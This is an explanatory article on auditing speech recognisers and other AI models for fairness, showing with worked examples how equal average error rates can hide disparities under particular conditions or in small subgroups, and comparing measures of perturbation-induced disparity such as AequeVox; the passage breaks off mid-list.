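# Subgroup robustness auditing of AI models: why models fair on average can be unfair under particular conditions

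## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit systematically tests whether an AI model works as well for one group of people as for another. It usually produces one error rate per group, such as women and men or speakers of two accents. Subgroup robustness auditing also tests the model under different conditions, such as background noise or dim lighting, and examines smaller sets of people within each group.

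Suppose a speech recogniser gets 6 words in 100 wrong for both men and women when they dictate at home, but 12 for men and 20 for women on a noisy street. An auditor who recorded everybody in quiet rooms would correctly find equal error rates there, but would miss the gap between men and women on the street.

The numbers are invented, but gaps of this kind occur. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Rajan and colleagues tested three commercial speech recognisers and found unfair results for women, non-native speakers and speakers of Nigerian English. *Fairness Testing* (2022) explains that their tool, AequeVox, alters the recordings and compares how much each group's error rate rises. By contrast, *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (2025) reports significantly more errors for men's speech than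 for women's when the noise was at least as strong as the speech, and no significant difference once the speech was 5 decibels stronger than the noise.

### The steps of a group audit

The auditor first chooses the groups, in practice from attributes that somebody has recorded, such as self-reported gender, ethnicity, age or accent. The audit also needs test data with known right answers, which for a speech recogniser means recordings that people have already transcribed. The auditor runs the model on the recordings, scores its output against the human transcripts and compares the groups' average scores. The disparity is the difference or ratio between two groups' results on the same measure.

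Most of the difficulty in measuring fairness comes from the test data. If one group's recordings contain rarer words or come from worse microphones, the disparity reflects the words and microphones as well as the voices. One remedy is to have everyone read the same text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Meta's Fair-Speech dataset, which holds about 26,000 recordings of US speakers reading the same prompted sentences. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) controls the speech more tightly by using a synthesiser to render 120 texts in 24 voices and ten speaking styles, so that every voice speaks every text in every style. This makes the test less realistic, because a synthetic voice that listeners perceive as elderly or Indian-accented is a stand-in for such speakers, and quirks of the synthesiser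 may affect the result.

### Error rates and fairness criteria

Word error rate (WER), the standard score for a transcript, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "please call me back before the end of the week" and the recogniser prints "please call me bark before end of the week today", it has made one substitution, one deletion and one insertion. The speaker said ten words, so the WER is 3/10, or 0.30. WER can exceed 1 because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

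Yes-or-no decisions require other measures. When a bank verifies callers by their voices, the false positive rate is the share of impostors whom the system accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of genuine customers whom it rejects. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states the common fairness criteria in terms of such rates. Demographic parity holds when the system accepts the same share of callers from each group, counting genuine customers and impostors together. Equalized odds holds when the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt and colleagues, 2016) formally defines equalized odds as the prediction being statistically independent of the group once the true answer is fixed.

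A system can satisfy equalized odds and still fail demographic parity. Suppose the bank's system rejects 10% of genuine customers and accepts 10% of impostors in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If 80 of 100 callers in one group are genuine, the system accepts 72 of them and 2 impostors, for a total of 74. If only 40 of 100 are genuine in the other group, it accepts 36 of them and 6 impostors, for a total of 42, so it falls far short of demographic parity. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) state that no system can meet both criteria when the share of actual positives (here, genuine callers) differs between groups and the predictions carry any information about the truth. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for the use in question before calling a model fair.

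Neither criterion applies directly to a transcript, because a transcript is not a yes-or-no outcome. Lin and colleagues suggest either counting a transcript as a failure when its WER exceeds a cut-off or applying the criteria word by word. In practice, most speech audits compare WER across groups.

### The 2020 audit of five commercial recognisers

Many later audits follow the example of *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in five US locations. The recordings of Black speakers came from a collection of African American English, a rule-governed dialect that the interviewees spoke to varying degrees. Those of white speakers came from a project on Californian speech.

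The auditors cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them across the two collections by speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length. That left 2,141 snippets from each collection, 19.8 hours in total. They also standardised the transcripts, for instance by removing filler words such as "um", which some recognisers include and others omit. Otherwise, part of the measured error would have come from differences in transcription style.

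The five systems had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Every system had a higher error rate for Black speakers, from Microsoft's, the most accurate (0.27 versus 0.15), to Apple's, the least accurate (0.45 versus 0.23). To check whether word choice explained the gap, the auditors compared 206 matched short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Error rates were still roughly twice as high for Black speakers, so the difference had to come from how the recognisers processed the sound.

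The size of the disparity depends on the metric. Average WER was a little under twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues also measured how often transcripts were useless, which they defined as a WER above 0.5. This was true of 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers', a ratio of about fourteen. For someone who needs a usable transcript of a court hearing or a job interview, this failure rate probably matters more than the average.

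All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region and race overlap, a weakness the auditors acknowledged. They argued that dialect was the better explanation because WER rose with the number of African American English features in a snippet. The identical-phrase test does not rule out region, since regional accents also change how people pronounce the same words.

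### Average results in recent systems

Speech recognisers have become far more accurate since 2020, and many now attach a large language model to the component that processes sound. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models from before and after that change. On Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest WER of seven ethnic groups with all nine models. The table gives WER in per cent for four of the models. The figures by ethnicity come from Fair-Speech, and those by gender come from Fair-Speech and Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of read sentences.

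| Model | White | Black | Women, Common Voice | Men, Common Voice | Women, Fair-Speech | Men, Fair-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 10.1 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models, but that rate is still three times its rate for white speakers. Progress has reduced errors for every group but left a wide ratio between groups, so Ginjala and colleagues advise auditors to publish each group's error rate alongside the ratio. Whisper-large-v3 has nearly equal error rates for Black and white speakers, and the difference is within the margin of error. But its word error rate for Asian speakers was 3.3%, about a third of its rate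 for either of the other two groups, so whether the model counts as fair depends on which groups the auditor compares.

A speech recogniser can be equally accurate for men and women on one test set but not on another. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the same error rate for both on Common Voice, but on Fair-Speech its error rate for men is more than twice that for women. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the varied sentences in Common Voice hide a difference that identical sentences reveal. This is plausible, but the two collections also have different speakers and recordings, so the cause remains uncertain. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which studied models that transcribe individual speech sounds, found similar error rates for men and women in three datasets, but that result may not hold on others.

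For accents, the evidence against steady improvement is stronger. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set they measured the gap between a standard variety, usually mainstream US English, and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. These gaps overstate what a typical minority speaker experiences because they are measured to the worst-served accent, but they show that newer models have not reliably narrowed them. Sometimes a new model was much worse. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, than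 the version of Whisper before it in the series.

A single WER can also hide which kinds of errors a model makes on a group's speech. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers for two features of the dialect: the shortening of final consonant clusters ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("she happy"). Omitting the verb raised the WER of the whole utterance. Shortening a cluster mostly caused errors in the word containing it and barely changed the utterance's WER, although that word may be the important one. Larger or better-trained versions of a model had lower overall WER but did not consistently reduce either effect.

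### Fair on average, unfair under certain conditions

All these results are averages over whatever recordings a dataset contains. In *Speech Robust Bench*, a set of 114 difficult test scenarios for recognisers, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier audits had commonly compared each group's overall WER, but that "models that are fair on average, may not be fair under certain conditions". Their own tests supported this, as models did worse for women in some datasets and for men in others. Lin and colleagues make the same point about the standard fairness criteria, which assess a system only under the recording conditions of a given dataset.

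Later work on speaker verification, which checks identity by voice, suggests the same pattern. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), the gap between men's and women's error rates, averaged over twelve models, was larger in all nine noisy conditions than in clean audio, though neither gender was consistently worse off. However, the noisy tests used far fewer trials than the clean ones, and small samples inflate such gaps by chance. Subgroup robustness audits are meant to measure how often equal averages hide unequal treatment, for whom, and by how much.

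An audit can miss a gap that appears only under a particular condition, either because the auditor never tested that condition or because averaging over the whole test set hides the gap. Koenecke and colleagues kept only interviews with generally good audio quality and no significant background noise. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of dialect, but it means their figures describe quiet recordings. Recording conditions can also vary unnoticed within a test set. In this study, the interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, where error rates were highest, were on cassette tape, while those from the other four sites were digital. The auditors thought this unlikely to affect their main results.

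An audit can also miss a gap in a subgroup that it doesn't separate out. In the 2020 audit, the average error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers combined 0.41 for Black men with 0.30 for Black women, a much wider spread than the 0.21 and 0.17 for white men and women. Error rates also varied by place, with a median of 0.38 in Princeville but 0.20 in Rochester, New York, close to the figures for the white speakers in California. Small subgroups are the easiest to miss. Metzger and colleagues observe that Meta's developers evaluated MMS on all of Common Voice, across all its languages. Minority accents are a small part of the English recordings and a smaller part of the total, so a model could fail almost completely on them without much change in the overall score.

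The two omissions can occur together. Koenecke and colleagues could separate Black men from Black women because the interviews recorded gender, but with the noisy recordings removed, they could not measure how well the five recognisers worked for Black men in a noisy room.

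## How equal averages can hide unequal treatment

An error rate for a whole group is a weighted average. The model has one error rate for the group in quiet rooms and another on noisy streets, and the overall figure depends on how much of the group's use takes place in each. If w₁ is the share of use in the first condition and e₁ is the error rate there, and so on for n conditions, the group's average error E is:

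E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The shares add up to 1. When WER is calculated over all the words in a test set, they are shares of words, not recordings. Demographers use the same sum. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* expresses a population's overall survival by multiplying the survival rate at each age by that age's share of the population and adding the results.

Whoever assembles the test set determines the shares in an audit, and these can differ widely from the shares in everyday use, which depend on where people use the model. An auditor may therefore find equal averages for two groups that the model serves very differently. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show four ways this happens.

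### Cancellation

Suppose two groups both use a speech recogniser in quiet places 80% of the time and in noisy places 20% of the time.

| | Error in quiet | Error in noise | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6% | 16% | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8% |
| Group B | 3% | 28% | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 28 = 8% |

Group B's error rate is 3 points lower in quiet and 12 points higher in noise. Quiet use is four times as common, so the two gaps cancel in the average. The rarer a condition is, the larger the gap an average can hide. If only 5% of use were noisy, a 1-point advantage in quiet would offset a 19-point disadvantage in noise.

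The tie also depends on the mix of recordings. If half the recordings were noisy, the averages would be 11% for group A and 15.5% for group B. If a tenth were noisy, they would be 7% and 5.5%. An auditor could therefore conclude that the same recogniser is fair, unfair to B or unfair to A, depending only on what share of the test recordings are noisy.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that if a model's outputs and the right answers have the same joint distribution in two groups, its average performance is the same for both. But two groups can have equal averages even when their distributions differ. Splitting the results by condition helps only if the conditions are narrow enough. A "noise" condition, for example, averages over traffic, music and other people's voices, so gaps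 between groups can cancel out within it too.

Something similar has happened in language models, although the comparison is between a model before and after training rather than between two groups of people. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender bias, then tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, while the other half include the information needed to answer.

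Across all questions, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three, and larger gains on the clear questions hid the fall. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain across attributes was 11.43% on clear questions and 3.68% on ambiguous ones, which average to about the reported overall gain of 7.56%. Part of the overall rise may have little to do with bias, because the training and test questions had a similar format. Mistral 7B also became much better at answering in the required form, which raises accuracy by itself.

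### Absence

If a condition is missing from the test set, its error rate has no effect on the measured average. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for both groups in quiet, but 10% for one group and 30% for the other in noise. An auditor who tests only quiet recordings will find a 5% error rate for both. But if a fifth of real use is noisy, the groups' average error rates in use are 6% and 10%.

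In the cancellation example, an auditor who tested only in quiet would even conclude that the recogniser works better for group B, although it works far worse for that group in noise. If the test data includes noisy recordings labelled as such, an auditor can find the gap by splitting the results by noise level. An auditor with no noisy recordings would need to collect new data to find it.

Auditors often have a good reason to limit the conditions they test. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that holding a factor constant makes it more likely that any remaining disparity comes from group membership. But this can hide other disparities. In their example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so an auditor who tests only in good lighting misses that disparity. They therefore consider holding factors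 constant an especially weak way to show that no disparity exists.

An evaluation can also leave out conditions unintentionally. Barocas and colleagues describe a shop that counts customers with a wall-mounted camera. If the developer evaluates the system on well-lit, front-facing photographs, the results probably won't reflect how it performs in the shop. In another example, a face-identification system can identify only the faces that a detection system has already found. If the auditor tests identification only on those faces, the data will omit the people the detector missed, and the audit won't show whether the detector misses some groups more often than others.

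### Dilution

The same formula applies when the shares are of subgroups of people instead of conditions. Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of the test data, and the model is wrong on 50% of that subgroup's cases but only 5% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.9%, which is 0.9 percentage points above the rate for everyone else.

This gives a limit on how bad the error for a subgroup can be, given the overall rate. Let p be the subgroup's share of the data, s its error rate and r the error rate for everyone else:

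E = ps + (1 − p)r

Since the error rate on the rest of the data, r, cannot be negative, the subgroup's error rate s can be at most E/p, where E is the overall error rate and p is the subgroup's share of the data. For a subgroup that makes up 20% of the data, an overall error rate of 5.9% limits its own rate to 29.5%. For one that makes up 2%, the limit is 295%, which rules out nothing when each answer is either right or wrong. To guarantee from the overall figure alone that no 2% subgroup has an error rate above 20%, a developer would need an overall error rate of 0.4% or less.

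*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for the worst-served fraction of a dataset. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and has an overall error rate of E, its error rate on the worst fraction α of the data is E/α, capped at 100%. A classifier with 90% accuracy is therefore wrong on every case in its worst tenth. Barocas and colleagues give an example in which that tenth is a group of people. The system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

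In the theorem, however, the worst tenth consists of the cases that the model got wrong, and those people may have nothing else in common. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that critics could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the set of people it misclassifies. A low average does not rule out the limit E/p, but whether a real subgroup comes close to it depends on how much the errors cluster among people who share some characteristic.

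In medical imaging, equal averages sometimes hide unequal treatment. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. Features of the affected subsets included low prevalence, poor labels and subtle visual signs.

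*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared subgroups found by a search with groups defined by recorded attributes, for a model that detects enlarged hearts. Among the groups defined by recorded attributes, Black patients had the largest disparity, with accuracy 0.03 below average and a larger share of enlarged hearts detected. Accuracy in the subgroups found by the search ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In one of them, the model detected 98.4% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 1.7% of patients without one, so it labelled almost everybody as ill. Differences in how common enlarged hearts were in each subgroup may explain some of the spread in accuracy, but the researchers concluded that they could not explain all of it.

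### Unequal exposure

In the fourth case, the model works equally well for both groups in every condition, but one group is in the difficult condition more often. Suppose the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in quiet and 25% in noise for everybody. One group uses it in noise half the time, so its average error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15%. The other uses it in noise a tenth of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7%. If the auditor balances the test set so that half of each group's recordings are noisy, both groups have an error rate of 15%.

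The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed a method that can separate such gaps from differences in how well the model works. As *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* explains, it splits the difference between two groups' overall rates into a part due to different rates within each category and a part due to different composition. For a speech audit, the first part is the difference in error rate in each condition times the average of the two groups' shares, summed over all conditions. The second is the difference in shares times the average of the two error rates, summed the same way. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.4 × 25 − 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, the whole gap.

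An auditor should look at the separate terms of each part as well as the totals. In the cancellation example, both parts total zero, but the first contains 2.4 points in one direction and 2.4 in the other.

Averages can also be equal when the model works worse for one group in every condition, if that group encounters difficult conditions less often. Suppose the recogniser gets 10% of group C's words wrong in quiet and 30% in noise, compared with 4% and 20% for group D. If 10% of C's words and 50% of D's are spoken in noise, both groups have an average error of 12%. An auditor who sampled recordings from everyday use would find no disparity, while one who tested both groups with equal amounts of quiet and noisy speech would find error rates of 20% for C and 12% for D.

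This is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two variables in the whole population reverses within its parts. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists several variants. In Yule's association paradox, a gap appears overall but in none of the parts, as with the 15% and 7% above. Neither this nor a full reversal can occur if both groups have the same mix of conditions, because a group with a higher error rate in every condition then has a higher error rate overall. Paraschou and colleagues describe their language-model result as Simpson's paradox, but it is closer to cancellation, since accuracy fell on only one of the two kinds of question.

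Pfohl and colleagues propose a test for whether exposure explains a gap. The auditor reweights the results for the whole population to match one group's mix of conditions, then compares the reweighted average with that group's actual average. In the example with 15% and 7%, giving everyone the first group's half-and-half mix produces that group's own average of 15%, so exposure accounts for the gap. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census survey data, using people's recorded characteristics in place of conditions. Those characteristics explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

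Sometimes unequal exposure is an accident of the test data. Barocas and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian than when they were Black or white. The institute noted that the time between the two photographs differed between groups, which might explain the result. Here it makes sense to remove the difference in timing, because it has little bearing on how the systems would perform in use.

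When one group really does spend more time in difficult conditions, its members experience the gap, and explaining the gap does not show that it is acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their test cannot distinguish a badly fitted model from a task that is hard for any model. A recogniser that copes poorly with noise for everyone would pass, even if its developer could easily have improved it. Halving the error rate in noise would reduce the two groups' averages from 15% and 7% to 8.75% and 5.75%, and the gap from 8 points to 3. An auditor therefore needs the error rates by condition to see how the model treats each group, and the share of each group's actual use that falls in each condition to see what that group experiences.

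### The checkerboard example

Differences in treatment can also cancel out when people are grouped by only one attribute at a time. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All accepted | None accepted | 50% |
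| White | None accepted | All accepted | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier accepts all Black men and white women but rejects all Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, acceptance rates are equal across races and across genders, so an auditor who checks only race and gender separately will miss the unequal treatment. The same can happen with error rates. If half the people in each group deserve acceptance, the false positive rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but 100% for Black men and white women and zero for Black women and white men.

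Checking every pair of attributes can still miss unequal treatment. Suppose a third attribute, such as being under or over 40, also divides each combination in half, and the classifier accepts only people who have an odd number of the traits "Black", "male" and "under 40". Its acceptance rate is then 50% for every single attribute and every pair, but either 0% or 100% for each combination of all three. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ full combinations, so ten attributes produce 1,024.

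Developers are unlikely to build such a classifier on purpose, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data. Barocas and colleagues discuss a less extreme case from the *Gender Shades* study, which tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall. Auditors who examined one attribute at a time would have seen a gap but underestimated it for women with darker skin.

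Auditors cannot demand equality for every possible subgroup, because the people the model got wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues require equality only for subgroups that a limited class of rules can define from the recorded attributes, and use a search algorithm to look for violations.

### Whether a gap in a rare condition matters

One objection to auditing by condition is that a gap confined to a rare condition causes little harm. A 12-point gap in a condition that makes up 1% of use adds only 0.12 points to the difference between two groups' averages. A developer with limited time might prevent more errors, including for the worse-served group, by improving the model in common conditions.

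The fairness measure of Kearns and colleagues also gives small subgroups little weight. It multiplies a subgroup's gap from the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, and requires the product to stay below a limit. In the dilution example, a gap of 44 points for 2% of people counts about the same as a gap of 1.8 points for half the population. They weight subgroups by size because nobody can estimate rates reliably for very small ones, which does not imply that harm to a few people is unimportant.

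The objection's main weakness is that a condition can be rare for the population but normal for one person. If 2% of all use takes place in noise, it could be that everyone uses the recogniser in noise 2% of the time, or that one person in fifty works on a factory floor and uses it only there. In the cancellation example, a factory worker from group B would have an error rate of 28%, not 8%. Lin and colleagues cite evidence of a related problem in speech emotion recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide very low accuracy for individual speakers.

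The objection also depends on all errors being equally harmful. Lin and colleagues list delayed emergency response among the physical risks of speech system failures. They also cite findings that medical dictation systems make more errors on accented speech, and that dictation errors include wrong drug names and doses. An auditor can allow for this by multiplying each condition's error rate by the harm an error does there. If emergency calls make up 1% of use and an error in one is a hundred times as harmful as an error elsewhere, emergency calls count for slightly more than all other use combined. The factor of a hundred is a judgement that people can reasonably dispute.

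The objection is strongest for conditions that are rare for everyone and in which mistakes do little harm, such as dictating a shopping list while a train passes. An auditor with a limited budget can reasonably leave out such a condition, as long as the published results list it as untested.

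## Measuring whether a perturbation harms one group more

Most audits create difficult conditions with a perturbation, a controlled change to the input that should not change the right answer. For instance, adding street noise to a recording makes it harder to transcribe but doesn't change what the speaker said. Since the same people say the same words in both versions, any rise in errors must come from the noise. An auditor can compare each group's error rates in quiet and in noise in several ways, some of which lead to opposite conclusions about which group the noise harms more, even on the same recordings.

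### Error in noise and error added by noise

Lin and colleagues set out a formal test in Definition 6 of their survey. For each group g, let R(g) be the model's average error on the original recordings and P(g) its average error on the perturbed ones. The group's degradation D(g) is the error that the perturbation adds:

D(g) = P(g) − R(g)

The first criterion limits the difference in error under the perturbation. For every pair of groups g and h:

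|P(g) − P(h)| ≤ ε

The second limits the difference in degradation:

|D(g) − D(h)| ≤ ε′

The auditor chooses the tolerances ε and ε′. Suppose both are 3 percentage points, and two models produce these invented results:

| | Error in quiet | Error in noise | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Model 1, group B | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Model 2, group A | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
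| Model 2, group B | 14% | 17% | 3 points |

Model 1 fails the first criterion because the groups' error rates in noise are 10 points apart, but it passes the second because noise adds 5 points for both. Model 2 passes the first, with a gap of 1 point, but fails the second because noise adds 9 points more for group A than for group B. Whether Model 2 is unfair to group A is debatable, because noise raises group A's error rate more, but its members still get slightly better transcripts than group B's.

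The two criteria are linked by the gap in quiet:

D(g) − D(h) = [P(g) − P(h)] − [R(g) − R(h)]

If a model is equally accurate for both groups in quiet, the last bracket is zero and the two criteria measure the same thing. Otherwise, the first measures the gap between the groups when they use the model in noise, and the second measures how much of that gap the noise causes, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to work on noise or on accents.

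P(g) averages over all the perturbation settings in the test as well as over people. Gaps in opposite directions can therefore cancel out, as in the earlier examples, unless the auditor applies the criteria to each setting separately.

Lin and colleagues adapted Definition 6 from a measure that Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2021 for adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to make a model fail. Their version uses realistic noise and distortion instead. A group could be more vulnerable to attacks than others but no more affected by street noise, so results for one kind of perturbation don't carry over to the other.

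### Differences and ratios

The usual measure of degradation for speech recognisers is the word error rate (WER) on perturbed speech minus the WER on clean speech, which Shah and colleagues call word error rate degradation. For a single group, this is D(g). Shah and colleagues also use it for recordings that were noisy to begin with, such as those of dinner parties, by subtracting the WER on a separate collection of audiobooks. The result then includes the effects of different speakers and vocabulary, so it isolates the effect of noise less well.

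To compare women and men, Shah and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio of their error rates:

log ratio = log₂(WER for women / WER for men)

A value of 0 means the error rates are equal, 1 means women's error rate is twice men's, and −1 means men's is twice women's. The logarithm makes the two directions symmetric, whereas the plain ratios would be 2 and 0.5.

Shah and colleagues average the error rates over all severity levels before taking the ratio, which gives the harshest levels the most influence. Suppose women's and men's error rates are 6% and 3% in mild noise, and 60% each in severe noise. The log ratio is 1 in mild noise and 0 in severe noise. But the average error rates are 33% and 31.5%, which give a log ratio of only 0.07, so the twofold gap in mild noise almost disappears.

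Ginjala and colleagues use the max/min ratio, the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, and count only groups with at least 50 recordings. To see what a perturbation does, they calculate the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = max/min ratio with the perturbation / max/min ratio without it

An amplification ratio above 1 means that the relative gap has widened. The groups with the highest and lowest error rates can differ between the two conditions, and a small group can change the ratio considerably. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise to accented speech, the max/min ratio for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 1.82 to 2.96, an amplification ratio of 1.63. Part of the rise came from the 99 recordings of Canadian speakers, whose error rate fell from 4.6% to 3.9% in noise, probably by chance. If the lowest error rate had stayed at its clean value of 4.4%, the amplification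 ratio would have been about 1.44.

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes another common measure, the WER gap. It expresses each group's error rate as a percentage above or below the average for the whole dataset, then subtracts the lowest of these percentages from the highest. The paper also recommends calculating each speaker's error rate before averaging over the speakers in a group. Suppose a group consists of one person who speaks 900 words with a WER of 5% and another who speaks 100 words with a WER of 45%. Pooling all the words gives a WER of 9%, which mostly reflects the person who spoke more, while averaging over the two speakers gives 25%.

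With more than two groups, the largest difference and the max/min ratio use only the highest and lowest rates. If four groups have error rates of 5%, 5%, 5% and 17%, the largest difference is 12 points. If a second group's rate rises to 17%, the difference is still 12 points, although twice as many groups are now badly served. Lin and colleagues list measures that use every group's rate, such as the standard deviation, which rises from 5.2 to 6 points in this example.

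### When the measures disagree

Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for group A and 10% for group B in quiet, and 20% and 30% in noise. If the groups are the same size, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | In quiet | In noise |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 5 points | 10 points |
| Max/min ratio | 2 | 1.5 |
| Log ratio (B to A) | 1 | 0.58 |
| WER gap, relative to the average | 67% | 40% |

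The absolute gap doubles, so an auditor who uses it would conclude that noise makes the recogniser less fair. An auditor who uses any of the other three measures, such as the amplification ratio (1.5/2 = 0.75), would conclude the opposite. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because noise added more points to group B's error rate (20, against 15 for group A) but multiplied group A's by a larger factor (four, against three for group B).

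The ratio of correct words widens in noise, even though the ratio of errors narrows. Assuming none of the errors are insertions, the recogniser gets 95% and 90% of words right in quiet, a ratio of 1.06, and 80% and 70% in noise, a ratio of 1.14.

If a perturbation raises the max/min ratio without lowering the lowest error rate, it must also widen the absolute gap, because the gap equals the lowest error rate times (the max/min ratio − 1). An amplification ratio above 1 is therefore good evidence that the perturbation has increased the disparity on both measures. If the amplification ratio is below 1, the absolute gap may have grown or shrunk.

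The right measure for an audit depends on the consequences of errors. Someone who corrects transcripts by hand must fix each wrong word, so the absolute gap reflects the extra work. Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio because it doesn't depend on the overall level of error, which makes models and datasets of different difficulty easier to compare. But the ratio becomes very sensitive to small differences when the best-served group has almost no errors. Error rates of 0.5% and 1.5% have a ratio of 3, although they differ by only one word in a hundred.

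### Low-accuracy parity

Relative gaps also shrink when a model performs badly for everybody, which Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". Of their nine speech recognisers, Wav2Vec2-large had the lowest max/min ratio of error rates between ethnic groups, at 1.58. Its error rates were 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B looks less fair by this measure, with nearly twice the ratio, but its error rate for Black speakers was far lower, at 8.5%.

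A severe perturbation can have the same effect. Suppose noise completely drowns out a share d of everyone's words, and the recogniser makes its usual errors on the rest. A group with an error rate of e in quiet then has an error rate in noise of:

d + (1 − d)e

If noise wipes out half the words, groups with error rates of 5% and 10% in quiet have rates of 52.5% and 55% in noise. The ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.05, and the absolute gap falls from 5 points to 2.5. The error rate also rises more for the group that had the lower rate in quiet (47.5 points against 45). Fairness would appear to improve by every measure in the table above, although the recogniser now gets more than half the words wrong for both groups. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups fell for all nine models.

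This is another reason to publish each group's error rate beside any ratio or gap. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that a narrow gap doesn't imply fairness if performance is poor for every group. An auditor could also set a maximum error rate for each group, which a uniformly bad model would exceed.

### AequeVox, an early method for speech

All the measures so far require a correct transcript of every recording. Rajan, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *AequeVox*, proposed a way to audit recognisers without one. Their method replaces the error rate with the disagreement between two recognisers that hear the same recording:

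1. The auditor divides the recordings by group and chooses one group as the base group.
2. Two recognisers transcribe the original recordings. For each recording, the program counts the differences between the two transcripts in the same way as for WER, but divides by the length of the longer one. The average over a group's recordings is its disagreement.
3. The program perturbs every group's recordings in the same way, for example by adding noise, and calculates the disagreement again.
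4. It subtracts the first figure from the second to find how much each group's disagreement has grown.
5. If the base group's disagreement has grown by more than another group's, and the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the program flags a violation against the base group. Each group takes a turn as the base group.

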